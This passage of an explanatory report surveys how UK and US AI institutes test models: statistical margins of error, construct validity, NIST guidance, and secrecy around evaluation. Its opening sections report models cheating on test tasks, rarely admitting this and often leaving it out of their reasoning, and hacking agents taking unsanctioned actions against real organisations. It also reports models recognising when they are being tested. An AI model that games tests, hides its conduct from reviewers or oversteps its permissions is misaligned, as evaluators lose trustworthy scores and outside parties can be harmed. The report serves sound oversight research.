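| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. Comparing them with CAISI's figures would not show whether cheating had increased, because the two institutes counted different things on different tasks.

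It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that how a developer trains a model matters a lot. But CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks. The more capable models generally cheated more often. Five models from two developers are too few to settle the question.

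To find out whether a model cheated, evaluators have to look at what it did, because its own answers and written reasoning are not reliable. When asked, the models in AISI's tests did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40%.

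### Reading the transcripts

A *transcript* records a whole run, including the instructions, the model's messages, the commands it ran and the results. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave each one to several AI reviewers, along with a list of known forms of cheating, examples of each, and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept cases whose ratings averaged at least 5. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. This check makes the published cases credible, but it cannot find cheating that the AI reviewers missed.

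AISI reviews transcripts manually before it publishes results on a model's abilities. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. That depends on reviewers being able to spot cheating, and AISI expects this may become harder as models improve.

Transcripts can also show that a low score is misleading. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's misuse detector in 30%. Others gave up quickly or often failed to use their tools as instructed. In pass rates alone, all of these would look like a lack of hacking skill, yet a refusal may disappear if an attacker gets around the model's safety training.

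*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from both institutes and several other organisations, describes a similar case. Models scored unexpectedly low on a hacking test, so the researchers read some of the transcripts and found models refusing to carry out important steps. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only a few refusals, because models phrased them in many different ways. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend that people read a sample of transcripts before designing an automated search, and check the search results afterwards.

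Once evaluators find a loophole, they can close it or discard the affected runs. CAISI rewrote unclear rules, took its coding tests offline and limited internet access in its hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved websites. Because real programmers and hackers use the internet, tests without it may underestimate what a model could do for them. But open access can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, although AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

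## How are the institutes trying to make test results more trustworthy?

Closing loopholes and raising token budgets help a test run as its designers intended, but evaluators still have to work out what the score means. CAISI's researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", and they list questions that their field has yet to answer. One is how well tests before release predict a model's usefulness, risks and effects afterwards. The US government's own testers therefore treat the evaluation gap as an open research problem. (By October 2026 the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but it published most of its work on measurement as CAISI.)

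### What a maths score measures

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Keller and colleagues use the example of mathematical reasoning. A benchmark records how often a model answers maths problems correctly, and people use that score to make claims about how well the model reasons. Memorised solutions can inflate the score, and arithmetic slips can lower it even when the model reasons well. The score fairly measures accuracy on those problems, but the claim about reasoning needs more evidence, such as a check that the score doesn't drop when the problems are reworded.

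In January 2026 CAISI published draft guidance for evaluators, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The guidance is voluntary and covers only benchmarks that software runs and scores. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks to suit, then implement and run the tests, then analyse and report the results. Many evaluators instead start with a popular benchmark and decide afterwards what the score shows.

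NIST took comments on its draft guidance, AI 800-2, until 31 March. Civil rights groups welcomed the draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) but wanted it expanded. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered new findings on the reliability of AI agents. NIST does not appear to have published a final version yet. Guidance that ten governments' institutes published in July 2026 still cites 800-2 as an initial public draft.

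### Two kinds of accuracy

Even when a benchmark tests the right ability, evaluators often leave unclear what its score is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities it could estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have included. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a company that wants a model to fill in 40 specific forms and has tested it on all 40. Most people who read a score on 200 chemistry questions want to know how the model would do on other chemistry questions, so they need generalized accuracy.

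The choice can change the margin of error greatly. In an invented example, a benchmark has 200 questions, and the evaluator runs a model on each one five times. The model has a 90% chance of success on each of 100 questions and a 10% chance on each of the rest, so its expected score is 50%.

For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, and the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency between runs. A single run with a chance *p* of success has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for both kinds of question. Averaging five runs divides this by 5, giving 0.018 per question, and averaging over the 200 questions divides it by 200. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the result:

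1.96 × √(0.018 / 200) ≈ 0.019, or about 1.9 percentage points.

For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions adds uncertainty, because a different set of 200 might have contained more easy ones. The model's chances of 0.9 and 0.1 are each 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.4² = 0.16. The evaluator has to add this to the 0.018:

1.96 × √((0.16 + 0.018) / 200) ≈ 0.058, or about 5.8 percentage points.

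The margin of error on the same 50% score is therefore about three times as wide for the wider class of questions as for the benchmark itself. Running the model more often would hardly narrow it. With 100 runs per question, the margin for benchmark accuracy would shrink to 0.4 points, but the margin for generalized accuracy would still be 5.6. Writing 600 more questions of the same kind would halve the original margin for generalized accuracy, to 2.9. An evaluator who treated the original 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate questions would report a margin of 3.1 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalized accuracy.

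Margins of this size can make a ranking unreliable. The Canadian government's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Comparing intervals is a crude method when both models have answered the same questions, but comparing their answers question by question leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the second model answered the same 83 questions correctly and four more. If the models were equally good, there would still be a one in eight chance that all four differences favoured the same model.

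### Ability and difficulty

As an alternative to simple averages, Keller and colleagues propose *generalized linear mixed models*, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, the chance *p* of a correct answer depends on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty.

The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions, which allows a conclusion about questions outside the benchmark. In the invented example, a model with an ability of 0 has a 90% chance on the easy questions, with a difficulty of −2.2, and a 10% chance on the hard ones, with a difficulty of +2.2. A better model with an ability of 1 would have a 96% chance on the easy questions and a 23% chance on the hard ones, averaging about 60%.

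The method can give narrower margins for generalized accuracy, but it requires extra assumptions. Analysts commonly assume, for example, that question difficulties follow a bell curve. The invented benchmark would violate this badly because its questions form two clusters with nothing in between. The method includes some ways to check its assumptions, and a failed check can reveal a problem with the benchmark itself.

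Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the methods produced similar accuracy figures on GPQA-Diamond, but the mixed model gave the narrowest margins of error for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a buyer could have no good reason to prefer the one ranked higher on a leaderboard, even if the ranking was correct.

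The method also revealed patterns that a single score doesn't show. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for them. On BIG-Bench Hard, models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. But a model tended to get the same table question right every time or wrong every time, while its answers to the logic questions were more likely to change between runs. This difference matters because asking again can expose an inconsistent answer but not an error that the model repeats every time.

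AISI's researchers have built a related tool, HiBayES, which also accounts for how runs are grouped by question and questions into larger sets. They designed it to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which is useful for agent tests because each run can be long and expensive.

### Precise answers to the wrong question

Better statistics cannot fix a test that measures the wrong ability. Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the benchmark. If written virology questions are a poor guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory, adding another 10,000 would shrink the margin of error without making the score a better guide. NIST AI 800-3 does not claim to solve this problem. Its difficulty estimates can help identify suspicious questions, but a benchmark made up entirely of sound questions can still measure the wrong ability.

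The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has given the most detailed official answer to this objection. Its members are the European Union and nine countries, including the UK and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The UK became its coordinator that month, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

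*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on NIST's draft and is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends that, before running any tests, they define the ability they want to test precisely, state what the definition leaves out, break the ability into components to measure separately, and explain why the tasks are relevant to the real world. To make a claim about mathematical reasoning, for example, an evaluator would have to decide whether it includes writing proofs, separate reasoning from arithmetic, and justify treating correct answers as a sign of either.

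This would expose many weak claims, because an evaluator who has to write down how a test relates to a real ability may notice that it doesn't. But the procedure produces an argument, which can be plausible and still wrong. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also excludes agent evaluations, red-teaming and uplift studies, though it points readers to other work on some of these methods. These three methods come closest to showing what people could do with a model, so the best-developed advice covers the tests furthest from real use.

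Following some of the advice also makes scores less precise. Like AISI, the Network wants evaluators to refine their methods on one set of questions and run the final test on another, and it calls not doing so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It suggests, as a rough starting point, keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test. In the invented example, that would leave about 50 of the 200 questions and double the margin for generalized accuracy from 5.8 points to 11.7. The Network notes that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning, but many tests of dangerous abilities are small, so their evaluators have to choose between a biased score and an imprecise one.

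Statistics and careful definitions cannot solve the problem of models recognising tests. The Network asks evaluators to report when a model states that it is being tested, and to discuss how this may have affected the results. It accepts that a model can recognise a test without stating so, and that how to measure this is still a research question.

### What the institutes agree on

The Network's members had already published points of agreement in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should set their objectives in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report uncertainty, check their results (for example by reading transcripts) and consider different languages and cultures. Evaluators should also make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.

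Few evaluators would object to any of this, but members had not settled what evaluators with small budgets should do first, how much evaluators should publish about dangerous abilities, or how strictly they should follow a standard report template. Members also had not agreed on whether every test needs a *risk model*, an account of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm.

By July, when the Network met in Seoul, individual members had proposed answers to some of these questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes two of these proposals. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask which results would change a decision, and to start with light tests that show whether a closer look is worthwhile. The Canadian institute favours openness by default, with exceptions for material such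 as weapons-related datasets and methods of getting around safeguards. These are the institutes' own views, not those of the whole Network.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) distinguishes a model from a *system*, the complete product that a company builds around a model with its own data, filters and tools. It warns that a model near the top of a leaderboard can still fail inside such a product. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy that the company then has to deal with. The scoring rule also has to fit the product. Checking that an agent used its tools in a set order makes sense if the company has prescribed that order, but otherwise it would fail an agent that reached the right result by another route.

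Tailoring a test in this way should make it a better guide to one product's performance, but it makes results harder to compare across products. If a hospital and a bank each design a good test for their own chatbot, they will not learn much about which chatbot is more reliable. Singapore AISI lists comparability as an unsolved problem, and no document from the Network solves it.

NIST moved further towards tailored testing in another draft, published in August 2026. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) asks organisations to build an assessment around their own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights supports the approach and warns that a passing score "can create the wrong kind of confidence" if people stop asking what the test was for.

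### Measuring what happens after release

Evaluators need to compare pre-release test scores with what happens later to find out whether the scores predict anything. Keller and colleagues observe that the field often neglects evaluation after release. NIST AI 800-4 is a first step towards changing this. NIST says the document uses practitioner workshops and a literature review to identify current practices and challenges in monitoring. It is therefore mainly a survey of the problem and cannot provide the comparison between scores and later behaviour. That comparison would require developers to record failures consistently and share them with whoever holds the earlier test results.

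Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, are another source of evidence. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance for these studies, with comments open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Uplift studies are hard to do well because a newer model may come out before participants finish, and people in the comparison group may use AI without telling anyone.

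*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on OECD.AI, tries to bring these efforts together. It gives its authors' views, not those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The post calls for evaluations that balance common standards with local needs, continue throughout a system's life, and suit the different roles of the companies that build and deploy models. It also calls for qualified examiners and a development process that includes governments, industry, academics and civil society.

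The roadmap gives a sensible list of the people and institutions that good testing needs, and its call for testing after release addresses a real weakness. But it does not explain the hard part, which is how to establish that a test predicts real outcomes. It also predicts that better evaluation will increase trust and adoption. Accurate tests may do that for good products, but they should also give people reasons to avoid bad ones.

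### Access, secrecy and independence

Good methods are of limited use to an institute that cannot access the models it needs to test. The US centre tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements. According to the OECD.AI post, it had agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI by mid-2026. That is wide coverage, but a developer that dislikes the tests could decline to renew its agreement.

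The centre's remit also raises a question about its independence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is supposed to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help secure US dominance of international standards. Its work with other governments has similar aims, including countering "authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). These aims give readers a reason to want full methods and data when the centre compares American models with Chinese ones, though they don't show that its measurements are biased. ISED recommends that evaluators disclose their relationships with developers, and a government evaluator's interest in the success of its own country's companies seems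 just as relevant.

The sharpest outside criticism is about secrecy. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start to use the framework. The advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court for information and received 132 pages of records. In September the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), who often criticises the AI industry, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew what the framework contained, and that the records had revealed it only "very partly".

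Evaluators have good reasons to keep some things secret. Secrecy limits data contamination, and tests about weapons may contain dangerous information. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme NIST started in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data. The US centre also works with private partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers one result, Scale AI's DualChem, which should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. These reasons justify hiding test questions, but not what a framework measures or how officials use the results. ISED suggests that evaluators who withhold a sensitive dataset should still explain how they created and checked it, and perhaps publish artificial examples, so that outsiders can judge the test without seeing the questions.
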